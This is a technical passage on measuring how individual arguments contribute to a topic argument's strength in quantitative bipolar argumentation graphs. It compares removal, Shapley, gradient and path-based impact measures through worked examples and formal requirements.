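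Adding the weighted changes gives −0.3125 for b and −0.0625 for c. Their sum is −0.375, which equals $0.125 - 0.5$, the final strength of a minus its base score. (The worked example in Kampik and colleagues (2024) prints this difference the wrong way round, though their general statement has it right.)

The contributions always add up to the total change in a's strength because each is an average over the orders in which the arguments can be added. If b is added first, it lowers a's strength by 0.25, and c then lowers it by another 0.125. If c is added first, it has no effect, and b then lowers a's strength by 0.375. In either order, the changes lead from the base score to the final strength, so they total −0.375, and so do their averages. The 0.125 reduction that requires both b and c is split equally between them.

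As in the credit example, a fair share does not predict the effect of any particular intervention. No single deletion in this graph changes the strength of a by 0.3125.

### Changing the base score slightly

The gradient contribution is the slope of the topic argument's strength as a function of another argument's base score:

$$\phi^{\partial}_a(x) = \frac{\partial \sigma(a)}{\partial \tau(x)} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon}(a) - \sigma(a)}{\varepsilon},$$

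where $\sigma_\varepsilon(a)$ is the strength of $a$ after the base score of $x$ has changed by $\varepsilon$. The question is now "what would happen if this argument started out slightly stronger or weaker?" Kampik and colleagues call this a fundamentally different question from the others, because it does not concern the argument's existence. It even makes sense for the topic argument itself, whose slope in the three-argument graph is 0.25, whereas nobody can delete the topic argument and then measure its strength.

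For this graph, the DF-QuAD formulas combine into

$$\sigma(a) = \tau(a)\,\bigl(1-\tau(b)\bigr)\,\bigl(1-\tau(c)\bigr).$$

The slope for b is $-\tau(a)(1-\tau(c)) = -0.25$, and the slope for c is $-\tau(a)(1-\tau(b)) = -0.25$. The slopes are equal, even though c affects a only through b, because the formula is symmetric in their base scores. Raising b's base score by 0.01 raises b's final strength by only 0.005, because c's support already closes half of the gap between b's base score and 1. Raising c's base score by 0.01 also raises b's final strength by 0.005, because c's support acts only on the half of the scale above b's base score. With base scores of 0.2 for b and 0.8 for c, the slope is −0.1 for b and −0.4 for c, although deleting b would still change a's strength more than deleting c would.

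The tie depends on the gradual semantics. The next table compares the values Kampik and colleagues report for DF-QuAD with those the same definitions give under QE.

| Measure | b, DF-QuAD | c, DF-QuAD | b, QE | c, QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.132 | −0.032 |
| Cut, then remove | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.100 | −0.032 |
| Shapley | −0.3125 | −0.0625 | −0.116 | −0.016 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.260 | −0.104 |

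Under QE, the slope for b is two and a half times the slope for c and about twice the whole loss of 0.132. That size would make no sense for a share of the loss, but it is possible for a slope because a gradient is a rate of change per unit of base score. A reader who takes it for an amount of strength can seriously misjudge what an argument contributed.

In the fraud-detection graph that Yin and colleagues (2023) analyse, the slopes are correct but do not explain why the topic argument lost strength. The topic argument, that an investigation should start, has a base score of 0.5 and a final strength of 0.254, and the system recommends an investigation only above 0.5. Argument 2, "It is a fraud case", supports the topic argument and has a slope of 0.499, meaning the rate at which the topic argument's strength changes with argument 2's base score. Argument 3, "It is not a fraud case", attacks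 the topic argument and has a slope of only −0.0078. Yet deleting argument 3 would raise the topic argument to 0.750 and reverse the recommendation, while deleting argument 2 would lower it by 0.25. Argument 3's slope is tiny because its supporters already raise its strength to 0.992, so its own base score hardly matters. Yin and colleagues suggest that the topic argument is weak roughly because the negative slopes are larger on average than the positive ones. In their table, however, the 29 positive slopes average about 0.017, and the 18 negative ones average about 0.0008 in size.

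An argument can also have a steep slope but currently matter little. In a six-argument example that Čyras and colleagues evaluate with QE, one supporter of the topic argument has a base score of just 0.2. Its slope, 0.158, is the second largest of the five, but deleting it would lower the topic argument's strength by only 0.018, a smaller change than deleting any of the other four would cause.

Setting a base score to 0 is different from deleting the argument. If b starts at 0, c's support still lifts it to 0.5, and a ends at 0.25. The change of 0.125 equals b's base score times the size of its slope. Yin and colleagues (2023) state that this product is exact under DF-QuAD whenever only one chain connects the two arguments. Their proof overlooks cases where lowering the base score to 0 changes whether attack or support is stronger. Suppose a topic argument with base score 0.2 has an attacker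 of strength 0.8 and a supporter of strength 0.5, neither with attackers or supporters of its own. Its strength is 0.14, and the attacker's slope of −0.2 predicts a rise to 0.3 if the attacker's base score goes to 0. The actual result is 0.6, because support moves a low base score much further than attack does. Where attack and support are equal, the slope may not exist. With the same base score of 0.2, making the attacker slightly stronger from that point lowers the topic argument's strength at a rate of 0.2, while making it slightly weaker raises the strength at a rate of 0.8. The problem does not arise if the argument at the balance point has a base score of 0.5, as every argument in the fraud graph does, or under QE, whose influence function is smooth.

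### Impact measures

Delobelle and Villata called their measure "impact", and a separate line of work on attack-only graphs has kept the name. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) first corrects the 2019 variant, which deletes the attackers of the argument under study and so also removes their effects elsewhere in the graph. The revised version removes only their attacks on that argument, as the variant for graphs with supports already did. The difference is clearest for an argument that attacks itself and has no other attacker. Its strength under the h-categoriser is 0.618, and without the self-attack it would be 1. The 2019 formula gives it an impact of 0 on itself, and the revised one gives −0.382.

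Al Anaissy and colleagues propose a second measure, which applies Shapley's idea locally. It divides the strength each argument loses among the direct attacks on that argument. To find the impact of a distant argument, it multiplies these shares along each path to the target, then adds the products for paths with an even number of attacks and subtracts those for paths with an odd number. The measure also works for sets of arguments and for graphs with cycles, where it sums over infinitely many paths. For the self-attacking argument, the sum converges to −0.276.

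The path-based measure differs from the Shapley contribution defined above. Take a chain in which c attacks b and b attacks a. Under the h-categoriser, the strength of a is 0.667, a loss of 0.333 from the maximum of 1. The path-based measure gives b an impact of −0.333 and c an impact of 0.167, which sum to only half the loss. This is because the shares of the direct attacks on a already add up to its full loss, and the impacts of more distant arguments are counted in addition. The Shapley contributions, which average over coalitions, are −0.417 for b and 0.083 for c, and they sum to the full loss.

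To compare their two measures, Al Anaissy and colleagues check nine principles under four semantics. The measures differ on Balanced Impact, which requires the impact of a set to equal the sum of its members' impacts. The path-based measure always satisfies it, by construction, but the revised removal measure never does. Delobelle and Villata had reported that their measure satisfied a version for pairs under the counting semantics, which scores an argument by counting its attackers and defenders and discounting distant ones. Al Anaissy and colleagues refute this with a graph in which the revised measure gives one argument an impact of −0.327 on the target and another −0.034, but the two together still have −0.327, because the second acts only through the first. It is debatable whether Balanced Impact is desirable because, as Al Anaissy and colleagues admit, it makes a set's impact easy to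 explain but rules out accrual, where arguments carry a different weight together than separately.

The path-based measure can also reveal odd behaviour in a semantics. In one small graph under the counting semantics, it assigns one of two attacks on an argument a loss of 0.85 and the other a gain of 0.11. The second attack therefore strengthens its target, which a user would hardly expect.

### What the measures cost

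One pass through an acyclic graph gives all final strengths, so removal takes one more pass for each argument measured, and the variant takes two. Measuring every argument in a graph of 48 by removal therefore takes 48 more passes, which a computer completes almost instantly.

Gradients take even less time to compute. Yin and colleagues (2023) report that under DF-QuAD the time needed grows only linearly with the number of arguments. They use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when training neural networks. After the ordinary pass from the outlying arguments to the topic argument, a second pass in the opposite direction computes the gradients for all the arguments together.

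Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute, because every additional argument doubles the number of coalitions. The fraud graph has 47 arguments besides its topic argument, hence $2^{47}$ subgraphs, or about 140 trillion. A computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need about four and a half years. Čyras, Kampik and Weng call the measure "in general computationally intractable". A program can reduce the number of coalitions by leaving out arguments that cannot reach the topic argument. Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2025), in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, treat several arguments as one player, which also reduces the number of coalitions but gives only one number for the group. Al Anaissy and colleagues argue that their path-based measure needs less computation because it forms coalitions only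 among the direct attackers of each argument. That helps when no argument has many attackers, but the measure computes a different quantity from the exact Shapley value.

The usual remedy is sampling, in which a program draws random orders of arrival, records how much the topic argument's strength changes when each argument arrives, and averages the changes for each argument. In the three-argument graph, a single random order gives c a contribution of either 0 or −0.125, while the true value is −0.0625. The typical error is 0.0625 divided by the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. With 100 orders, the error is about 0.006, a tenth of c's contribution.

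Sampling therefore adds a source of unfaithfulness that the exact measure does not have. Two runs on the same graph can rank arguments with similar contributions differently, and an argument that helps in some coalitions and harms in others can receive the wrong sign. Checking that the contributions sum to the total change will not reveal the error, because the changes in every sampled order sum to exactly that total. Repeating the calculation with new orders reveals it, and the spread between runs belongs in the explanation alongside the contributions.

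## Requirements on a faithful measure, and why they conflict

Removal, Shapley and gradient contributions differ even when calculated exactly, so more accurate calculation cannot show which of them is faithful. Kampik and colleagues (2024) used an axiomatic approach to determine which requirements each measure meets on acyclic graphs.

### The requirements

Let $\phi_a(x)$ be the contribution that a measure assigns to argument $x$, with $a$ as the topic argument. As before, $\sigma_{-x}(a)$ is the strength of $a$ after deleting $x$, and $\sigma_{x \leftarrow s}(a)$ is its strength after replacing the base score of $x$ with $s$.

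| Requirement | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| Contribution existence | If $\sigma(a) \neq \tau(a)$, then $\phi_a(x) \neq 0$ for at least one argument $x$ other than $a$. |
| Adding up | The contributions of all arguments other than $a$ sum to $\sigma(a) - \tau(a)$. |
| Directionality | If no chain of edges leads from $x$ to $a$, then $\phi_a(x) = 0$. |
| Strong faithfulness | For every $s$ from 0 to 1: if $\phi_a(x) > 0$, then $\sigma_{x \leftarrow s}(a)$ is above $\sigma(a)$ when $s > \tau(x)$ and below it when $s < \tau(x)$. If $\phi_a(x) < 0$, the reverse holds. If $\phi_a(x) = 0$, then $\sigma_{x \leftarrow s}(a) = \sigma(a)$. |
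| Local faithfulness | The conditions for positive and negative contributions hold for every $s$ within some distance $\delta > 0$ of $\tau(x)$. There is no condition on a contribution of 0. |
| Counterfactuality | If $\phi_a(x) > 0$, then $\sigma(a) > \sigma_{-x}(a)$. If $\phi_a(x) < 0$, then $\sigma(a) < \sigma_{-x}(a)$. If $\phi_a(x) = 0$, then the two are equal. |

Local faithfulness and counterfactuality also have quantitative versions, which fix the size of the contribution as well as its sign. Quantitative counterfactuality requires $\phi_a(x) = \sigma(a) - \sigma_{-x}(a)$. Quantitative local faithfulness requires that changing the base score of $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes the strength of $a$ by $\varepsilon \cdot \phi_a(x)$, apart from an error that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$.

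Counterfactuality allows a contribution of 0 only if deleting the argument changes nothing, but local faithfulness always allows it, because an argument's effect may be about to change direction, and then neither sign would be right. Yin and colleagues (2026) adapt both requirements to comparisons between two topic arguments, and their version of counterfactuality also always allows 0. A measure that gave every argument a contribution of 0 would therefore satisfy both of their requirements.

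### Which measure meets which requirement

Kampik and colleagues tested removal, its cut-then-remove variant, Shapley and the gradient under QE, DF-QuAD, squared DF-QuAD, the Euler-based rule and the "top" Euler-based rule. Squared DF-QuAD keeps DF-QuAD's products but uses a different influence function. The "top" Euler-based rule counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter. The table lists the semantics under which they found that each measure meets each requirement.

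| Requirement | Removal | Cut, then remove | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | QE, Euler-based | QE, Euler-based | all five | QE, Euler-based |
| Adding up | none | none | all five | none |
| Directionality | all five | all five | all five | all five |
| Strong faithfulness | none | none | none | none |
| Local faithfulness | none | none | none | all five |
| Counterfactuality | all five | none | none | none |

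Of the four measures, only Shapley gives contributions that add up, only the gradient is locally faithful, and only plain removal is counterfactual. The last two results are less informative than they look, because quantitative local faithfulness restates the definition of a derivative and quantitative counterfactuality restates the definition of removal. Kampik and colleagues decline to write a requirement for the cut-then-remove variant because it would be "deliberately designed" for that measure, but the same objection applies to some extent to these two requirements.

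Adding up is a more substantial result, since it takes a theorem to show that Shapley's averages sum to the total. But a measure can meet this requirement and still be useless. For example, it could split the topic argument's total change equally among all the arguments that have a chain to it. This measure would add up and respect direction, but nobody could learn anything from it about the individual arguments.

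The cut-then-remove variant can fail counterfactuality when an argument has a base score of 0 and gets all its strength from a supporter. Cutting that support leaves the argument with no strength, so its contribution is 0 even if deleting it would change the topic argument's strength considerably. Shapley contributions can fail by having the wrong sign. In the DF-QuAD counterexample, deleting an argument raises the topic argument's strength by 0.0109, yet the argument's Shapley contribution is positive, at 0.0021. Under QE, the figures are 0.0149 and 0.00005. These contributions are tiny, but a later example will show that larger ones can also conflict with the effect of deletion.

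Two entries in the table are overstated. One is the gradient's local faithfulness under all five rules, which fails when attack and support are equal. The other is contribution existence under QE for removal and its variant. Suppose p and q have base scores of 1, r and t have base scores of 0, and the topic argument a has 0.5. Argument p attacks r and t, q supports them, and p, r and t all support a. The attack and support on r cancel out, as do those on t, so both stay at 0, and p alone raises a to 0.75. Without p, q raises r and t to 0.5 each, and together they support a exactly as strongly as p did. Deleting any one of the four arguments therefore leaves a at 0.75, so all four contributions are 0, although a is 0.25 above its base score. The published proof assumes that some direct neighbour of a has non-zero strength and no second route to a. Here the only neighbour with non-zero strength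 is p, which also affects a through r and t. The claim covers every acyclic graph, although such exact cancellation must be rare in practice.

Kampik and colleagues also considered a requirement called proximity but left it off their main list. If every chain from c to the topic argument passes through b, proximity requires b's contribution to be at least as large as c's, ignoring signs. They found no measure that satisfies it under any of the semantics, though they left open whether the gradient does under the top Euler-based rule. In one of their QE examples, c weakens b so much that deleting b changes the topic argument's strength by only 0.0012. Deleting c changes it by 0.0037, because b regains its strength.

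### A graph on which no contribution is right

Kampik and colleagues show that the conflict between counterfactuality and local faithfulness does not come from a badly designed measure. They use the graph mentioned earlier, in which e supports three arguments, b, c and d, each with a base score of 0. Argument b supports the topic argument a, which has a base score of 0.5, while c and d attack it.

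Let $x$ be e's base score. Under DF-QuAD, e lifts b, c and d from 0 to exactly $x$. The support for a is then $x$, and the attack on it is $1 - (1-x)^2 = 2x - x^2$. The attack exceeds the support by $x - x^2$, so

$$\sigma(a) = 0.5\,\bigl(1 - x(1-x)\bigr).$$

When $x$ is small, attack grows about twice as fast as support, because e strengthens two attackers and one supporter. When $x$ is close to 1, attack is nearly at its maximum and hardly grows, while support keeps growing. The strength of a therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.375 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 0.5 as $x$ goes to 1.

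| Base score of e | Strength of a | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.3 | −0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.083 |
| 0.7 | 0.395 | −0.105 | +0.2 | −0.093 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.083 |

The removal contribution is $\sigma(a) - 0.5$, since without e the other three arguments have no strength. The gradient is $x - 0.5$. The Shapley contribution takes a little more work. At $x = 0.7$, e raises a by 0.35 if it joins b alone, lowers it by 0.35 if it joins either attacker alone, and lowers it by 0.455 if it joins both attackers. It lowers a by 0.105 if it joins all three arguments, and it has no effect on the remaining coalitions. The weights are 1/12 for coalitions of one or two arguments and 1/4 for the coalition of three, which gives

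$$\frac{0.35 - 0.35 - 0.35 - 0.455}{12} - \frac{0.105}{4} \approx -0.093.$$

At $x = 0.7$, no measure can assign e a contribution that satisfies both counterfactuality and local faithfulness. Deleting e would raise a's strength from 0.395 to 0.5, so counterfactuality requires a negative contribution. But lowering e's base score slightly, to 0.69, would reduce a's strength to about 0.393, so local faithfulness rules out a negative one.

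Kampik and colleagues present the case $x = 0.5$, the turning point, where the slope is 0 and any small change to e's base score, up or down, strengthens a. Local faithfulness therefore rules out every contribution except 0, and counterfactuality rules out 0 because deleting e would change a. The same conflict is easier to see at $x = 0.7$, where the slope and the effect of deletion have opposite signs. At $x = 1$, removal gives no effect, gradient a positive one and Shapley a negative one.

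The same graph shows why no measure can be strongly faithful: no single sign describes the effect of every change to e's base score. If that score starts at 0.2, raising it to anything below 0.8 weakens a, raising it to exactly 0.8 leaves a unchanged, and raising it above 0.8 strengthens a.

Other semantics have the same problem. Kampik and colleagues give a QE graph in which an argument's removal contribution is −0.011 and its slope is +0.030, and a graph for the Euler-based rule in which these values are +0.0016 and −0.002. In their examples for squared DF-QuAD and the top Euler-based rule, the removal contribution is positive but a small rise in the base score has no effect. This last case is a conflict under their definition of local faithfulness, which requires the strength to change, but not under the 2026 version by Yin and colleagues, which also accepts no change.

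### When one argument would have been enough

Saturation also makes counterfactuality and adding up conflict. In the earlier case, two attackers of strength 1 reduce a topic argument from 0.5 to 0 under DF-QuAD. Removal, its variant and the gradient all give both attackers 0, so they account for none of the loss. Shapley gives each attacker −0.25.

Under QE, a second attacker always has some further effect. The topic argument's strength falls by 0.4, to 0.1. Removal gives each attacker −0.15 and the gradient gives each −0.08, so both satisfy contribution existence, but neither set of contributions adds up to the loss. Shapley gives each attacker −0.2, and these contributions do add up to it.

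With more arguments, the gap widens. Kampik and colleagues plot the contribution of a single supporter when a topic argument with a base score of 0.5 has between one and twenty supporters, all of strength 1, under QE. The formulas give these values:

| Number of supporters | Final strength | Removal, each | Gradient, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
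| 5 | 0.981 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.00013 | 0.00012 | 0.025 |

With twenty supporters, the removal contributions sum to about 0.0027, roughly half a per cent of the strength the topic argument has gained. Contribution existence still holds, so it guarantees little. Kampik and colleagues think such small numbers can mislead, since each supporter still has a substantial share in the result. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads the numbers as shares. But removing any one supporter would barely weaken the topic argument, and someone who wants to know whether a doubtful source matters needs that information. The Shapley value of 0.025 would suggest a loss nearly 200 times too large.

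The zeros under DF-QuAD also depend on measuring arguments one at a time, since deleting both attackers together restores the topic argument to 0.5. Naudot and colleagues note that a measure for sets of arguments can satisfy contribution existence where the corresponding measure for single arguments violates it.

### When attack and support are equal

Under DF-QuAD, the gradient of an argument's strength may not exist where attack and support are equal, because the strength has a kink there unless the argument's base score is 0.5.

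Suppose a topic argument has a base score of 0.8, one attacker and one supporter, both of strength 0.5 and with no attackers or supporters of their own. The attacker and supporter cancel out, so the topic argument stays at 0.8. Raising the attacker's base score by 0.01 lowers the topic argument's strength by 0.008, a slope of −0.8. Lowering the attacker's base score by 0.01 raises the topic argument's strength by only 0.002, a slope of −0.2. Because the two slopes differ, the derivative does not exist at this point, and the attacker's gradient contribution is undefined.

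Yin and colleagues (2023) define the gradient contribution as a limit over changes in both directions and state that it always exists. In this case their formula gives −0.8 for the attacker and +0.2 for the supporter. Both are slopes for an increase in the base score, and their proof considers only increases. Kampik and colleagues state that the influence function of DF-QuAD is differentiable, which is true only for a base score of 0.5. They acknowledge that some members of another family of influence functions have points without a derivative. Squared DF-QuAD uses one of these and has the same kink. The top Euler-based rule has a kink wherever two attackers tie for strongest. The theorem of Kampik and colleagues still holds, because it covers only differentiable semantics, but under three of the five rules it does not apply to some graphs.

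Both slopes in this example are negative, so any negative number for the attacker is locally faithful. The slopes differ in size, however, so an explanation should give both. A single slope can also mislead near a tie. If the attacker has a base score of 0.49, the slope is −0.2. Based on that slope, raising the base score to 0.6 should lower the topic argument's strength by 0.022, but the actual drop is 0.082 because attack overtakes support almost at once.

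QE has no kink because its curve is flat where attack and support balance. In the same graph under QE, the slopes for the attacker and the supporter are both 0, but deleting the attacker would still raise the topic argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.84, and raising the attacker's base score to 1 would lower it to 0.64. The gradient is therefore either undefined or uninformative in balanced debates, where people are most likely to ask what could change the result.

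### Deleting an argument or setting its base score to 0

Researchers use the word "counterfactuality" for two different tests. Kampik and colleagues delete the argument and all its edges. Yin and colleagues (2023) also describe their test as removing the argument, but their formal definition sets its base score to 0 and leaves it in the graph. Their 2026 paper on contrasts uses deletion.

Under DF-QuAD and QE, the two tests agree unless the argument's supporters outweigh its attackers. If they don't, an argument with a base score of 0 has a final strength of 0 and so has no effect on other arguments. Under the Euler-based rule, the two tests always agree, because an argument with a base score of 0 stays at strength 0 however much support it has.

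A measure can pass one test and fail the other. In the three-argument graph, where c supports b and b attacks a, let c have a base score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, c raises b's strength to 1 whatever b's base score is, and a's strength falls to 0. The gradient for b is 0, and setting b's base score to 0 leaves a unchanged, so the gradient passes the 2023 test. But deleting b would restore a to 0.5, so the gradient fails the other test.

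Setting an argument's base score to 0 and deleting the argument can change the strength of a in opposite directions. In the graph where e supports b, c and d, if e has a base score of 0.5 and we add an argument g with a base score of 0.6 that supports e, then e has a strength of 0.8 and a has a strength of 0.42. Setting e's base score to 0 leaves e with a strength of 0.6 from g's support and lowers a to 0.38, whereas deleting e raises a to 0.5. The appropriate test depends on what the reader can do. A moderator who can strike an argument from the record needs to know the effect of deleting it, while an analyst who can only withdraw confidence in it, without removing its supporters, needs to know the effect of setting its base score to 0.

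The wordings also differ in that the 2023 version accepts a negative contribution if deleting the contributor raises the topic argument's strength or leaves it unchanged, while Kampik and colleagues require it to rise. For example, an attacker with a base score of 0 has a negative gradient because it would weaken the topic argument if it had any strength, but deleting it changes nothing. Kampik and colleagues use such an attacker to show that the gradient violates counterfactuality for three of the five semantics, a much milder fault than having the wrong sign.

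### What to do about the conflict

Most researchers would choose the measure according to the question being asked, as Kampik and colleagues propose. Yin and colleagues (2026) agree. They find the same three-way split when they compare two topic arguments, and they do not regard counterfactuality, local faithfulness or their version of adding up as essential.

This seems the right default, but it gives whoever writes the explanation considerable freedom. With e at 0.7 in the conflict graph, the writer can correctly report −0.105 to make e look harmful or +0.2 to make it look helpful. An organisation that explains decisions to outsiders should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results, and state which question the measure answers alongside each figure.

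One can also report several measures together, as Kampik and colleagues do for a graph that a recommender system built from film reviews. Acting and directing support the film's rating, writing attacks it, and two actors support acting. Under DF-QuAD, the rating rises from a base score of 0.79 to about 0.848.

| Argument | Removal | Shapley | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.0514 | 0.0447 | 0.176 |
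| First actor | 0.0078 | 0.0041 | 0.156 |
| Second actor | 0.0111 | 0.0058 | 0.159 |
| Directing | 0.0078 | 0.0112 | 0.156 |
| Writing | −0.0042 | −0.0081 | −0.21 |

The signs agree across the columns, and acting always has the largest positive contribution. But the contribution of writing is the smallest in magnitude when measured by removal and the largest when measured by gradient. The reviewers barely criticised the writing (the criticism has a base score of 0.02), so removing that criticism would change the rating little. The rating would still be more sensitive to stronger criticism of the writing than to an equal change anywhere else. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting either alone, provided the reader knows what each one measures.

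Disagreement between measures can also be a sign that an argument's effect changes direction. If an argument has no supporters, and its removal contribution and slope have opposite signs, its effect must reverse somewhere between a base score of 0 and its present one. Matching signs don't rule out a reversal, however. With e's base score at 0.2, both numbers are negative, but the effect still reverses at 0.5. For a very important argument, a plot of the topic argument's strength against that argument's base score is better than any list of contributions, because it shows the turning points directly. Each plotted point takes one pass through the graph.

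A more drastic response is to restrict the graphs. Kampik and colleagues define a class of graphs in which raising an argument's base score from 0 to 1 never makes the strength of any other argument both rise and fall. They conjecture that the gradient is strongly faithful on these graphs. This is easy to prove for slopes other than 0. Because the effect never reverses, a positive slope means that every increase in the base score must strengthen the topic argument and every decrease must weaken it. For slopes of 0, the conjecture is false under both QE and DF-QuAD. Under QE, the balanced graph with one attacker and one supporter belongs to the class and the attacker's slope is 0, but raising the attacker's base score to 1 lowers the topic argument from 0.8 to 0.64. Under DF-QuAD, a topic argument with a base score of 0, an attacker of strength 0.5 and a supporter of strength 0.3 stays at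 0 under small changes, but rises to 0.5 if the supporter's base score goes to 1.

Even within the restricted class, an argument's slope and removal contribution can have opposite signs. The graph with the added argument g belongs to the class, because g's support keeps e at 0.6 or above, where a stronger e only strengthens a. Yet e has a slope of +0.12 and a removal contribution of −0.08. Removal contributions can also still fail to add up to the loss. The original three-argument graph is in the class, but its removal contributions sum to −0.5 when the loss is 0.375. A stricter rule, which allows only one chain from each argument to the topic argument, does prevent the opposite signs, but it excludes e and every other argument that works both for and against the same conclusion.

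## Several paths, single relations and groups of arguments

In the conflict graph of the previous section, three paths, or chains of attacks and supports, lead from e to the topic argument. An argument with more than one path to the topic argument is a multi-path argument. Yin and colleagues (2023) state six requirements that gradient contributions meet under DF-QuAD when an argument has exactly one path, and they give counterexamples to each of the six for multi-path arguments.

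### One path or several

Under DF-QuAD, an argument's strength is linear in its own base score, and in the strength of any one attacker or supporter while the others stay the same. If x has only one path to the topic argument a, changing x's base score alters one argument at each step, so a's strength is linear in x's base score. The slope is therefore constant and predicts the effects of large changes as exactly as those of small ones. The exception, described earlier, is when the change affects whether attack or support is stronger at a later argument on the path. A nonzero slope then still has the right sign, but its size can be wrong.

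When two paths meet again, the function can curve. Suppose d supports b and c, which both support a, and all base scores are 0.5 except d's, which is $x$. Then b and c each have strength $0.5 + 0.5x$, and the product in DF-QuAD turns this into a square:

$$\sigma(a) = 1 - 0.125\,(1-x)^2.$$

At $x = 0.5$ the slope is 0.125, so slope times base score is 0.0625. But a's strength would fall by 0.094 if d's base score dropped to 0, because the curve is steeper at lower $x$.

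Yin and colleagues' other main counterexample is a mirror image of the conflict graph. Argument e has a base score of 0.6 and supports three arguments with base scores of 0. Two of these support a, which has a base score of 0.1, and the third attacks a, so $\sigma(a) = 0.1 + 0.9\,x(1-x)$, where $x$ is now e's base score. In the table, "product" means slope times base score, and "actual change" is the change in a's strength when the argument's base score goes to 0.

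| Requirement | What it demands | How it fails with several paths |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The product equals the size of the actual change, with the matching sign. | For d, the product is 0.0625 and the actual change 0.094. |
| Counterfactuality | The slope's sign matches the actual change. | For e, the slope is −0.18, yet a falls from 0.316 to 0.1. |
| Agreement | Arguments with products of equal size cause equal actual changes. | Give a an attacker with base score 0.125. Its product matches d's in size, but the changes are 0.0625 and 0.094. |
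| Monotonicity | The argument with the larger product causes the larger actual change. | With an attacker of 0.15, the products are 0.075 and 0.0625 for d, but d causes the larger change. |
| Qualitative invariability | The slope never changes sign as the base score varies. | For e, the slope is −0.18 at 0.6 and +0.18 at 0.4. |
| Quantitative invariability | The slope never changes at all. | The same example. |

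The earlier rule, by which an odd number of attacks rules out a positive slope and an even number a negative one, also requires a single path. It holds there because the slope is a product with one factor for each relation, negative for an attack and positive for a support. With several paths, the slope is the sum of these products. When e is at 0.6, the two paths through supporters add 0.36 each and the path through the attacker subtracts 0.9, so the slope is −0.18. At 0.4, the supporters duplicate each other less, so their paths add 0.54 each and the slope is +0.18.

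The sign can be certain even when there are several paths. If every path has an even number of attacks, as d's paths do, the slope cannot be negative, and if every path has an odd number, it cannot be positive. A program can count the even and odd paths from every argument in one pass through an acyclic graph, so an explanation could easily flag the arguments whose direction may reverse.

Yin and colleagues call the failures "a feature, not a bug" in a method meant to be faithful to the semantics. They argue that DF-QuAD's own properties, such as balance and monotonicity, guarantee only the effects of direct attackers and supporters, so nobody should expect more from an explanation.

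This is convincing for the two invariability requirements. In the mirror graph, strengthening e helps a at one base score and harms it at another, so a score that showed otherwise would be wrong. It is less convincing for the other four, which all compare the slope with what happens when the base score goes to 0. Anyone can compute that change directly, with one more pass per argument, and report it as the score. Such a score would match the actual change on every graph and be just as faithful to DF-QuAD. Those four failures therefore come from using the slope at one base score to describe how strength changes over a whole range of them.

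### A rumour with seven replies

Even when every argument has one path and every score is correct, the scores can mislead a reader who adds them up. Yin and colleagues apply gradient contributions to a Twitter thread from a rumour-detection system by Kotonya and Toni. The source tweet reports up to 20 hostages in a café in Sydney. Seven replies support or attack the tweet or one another, and every base score is 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the tweet ends with a strength of 0.59375, which is above 0.5, so the system classifies it as true.

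The table adds Shapley contributions and the products of slope and base score to their figures. No reply has a supporter, so lowering a reply's base score to 0 has the same effect as deleting it. The products are therefore also the removal contributions.

| Reply | Role | Tweet's strength if the reply's base score is 0 | Slope | Slope × base score | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: "yeah terrible" | supports the tweet | 0.40625 | 0.3750 | 0.18750 | 0.208 |
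| B: "pretty sure it was" | supports the tweet | 0.53125 | 0.1250 | 0.06250 | 0.146 |
| F: "this number is ridiculous" | attacks D | 0.56250 | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.029 |
| G: "not convincing at all" | attacks F | 0.62500 | −0.0625 | −0.03125 | −0.013 |
| H: an insult | attacks F | 0.62500 | −0.0625 | −0.03125 | −0.013 |
| E: "nonsense" | attacks B | 0.65625 | −0.1250 | −0.06250 | −0.042 |
| D: "all reports say 13" | attacks the tweet | 0.81250 | −0.4375 | −0.21875 | −0.221 |
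| Sum | | | −0.1250 | −0.06250 | 0.094 |

Each product correctly predicts what happens if that one reply loses its base score. But the products sum to −0.0625, although the replies raised the tweet's strength by 0.09375. A reader who adds them up would wrongly conclude that the replies lowered the tweet's strength.

The gap of 0.15625 has three causes. B and C overlap as supporters, so 0.0625 of their joint effect appears in neither row. E reduces B's figure by 0.0625, and E's own row subtracts the same amount again. The remaining 0.03125 arises in the same way among D and the replies beneath it. The Shapley contributions, by contrast, sum to the actual rise.

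The scores also show a weakness in the graph. C is the only supporter whose removal would lower the tweet's strength below 0.5 and reverse the verdict, but its text, "yeah terrible", expresses dismay and gives no evidence about the number of hostages. A question-and-answer explanation of the same graph would name B and C as supporters but would not show how much more the verdict depends on C.

### Crediting attacks and supports

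An argument that helps the topic argument along one path and harms it along another still gets only one score. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments’ Strength*, therefore score the attacks and supports instead. They use the Shapley formula with relations as the players, so a coalition is a set of relations and all arguments stay in the graph. Under any semantics that satisfies stability, the empty coalition leaves the topic argument at its base score, so the scores add up to its final strength minus its base score.

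In their main example, z attacks d, d attacks both b and c, and b and c both support a. All base scores are 0.5, and a's final strength under DF-QuAD is 0.8047.

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| b supports a | 0.16875 |
| c supports a | 0.16875 |
| d attacks b | −0.0318 |
| d attacks c | −0.0318 |
| z attacks d | 0.0307 |
| Sum | 0.3047 |

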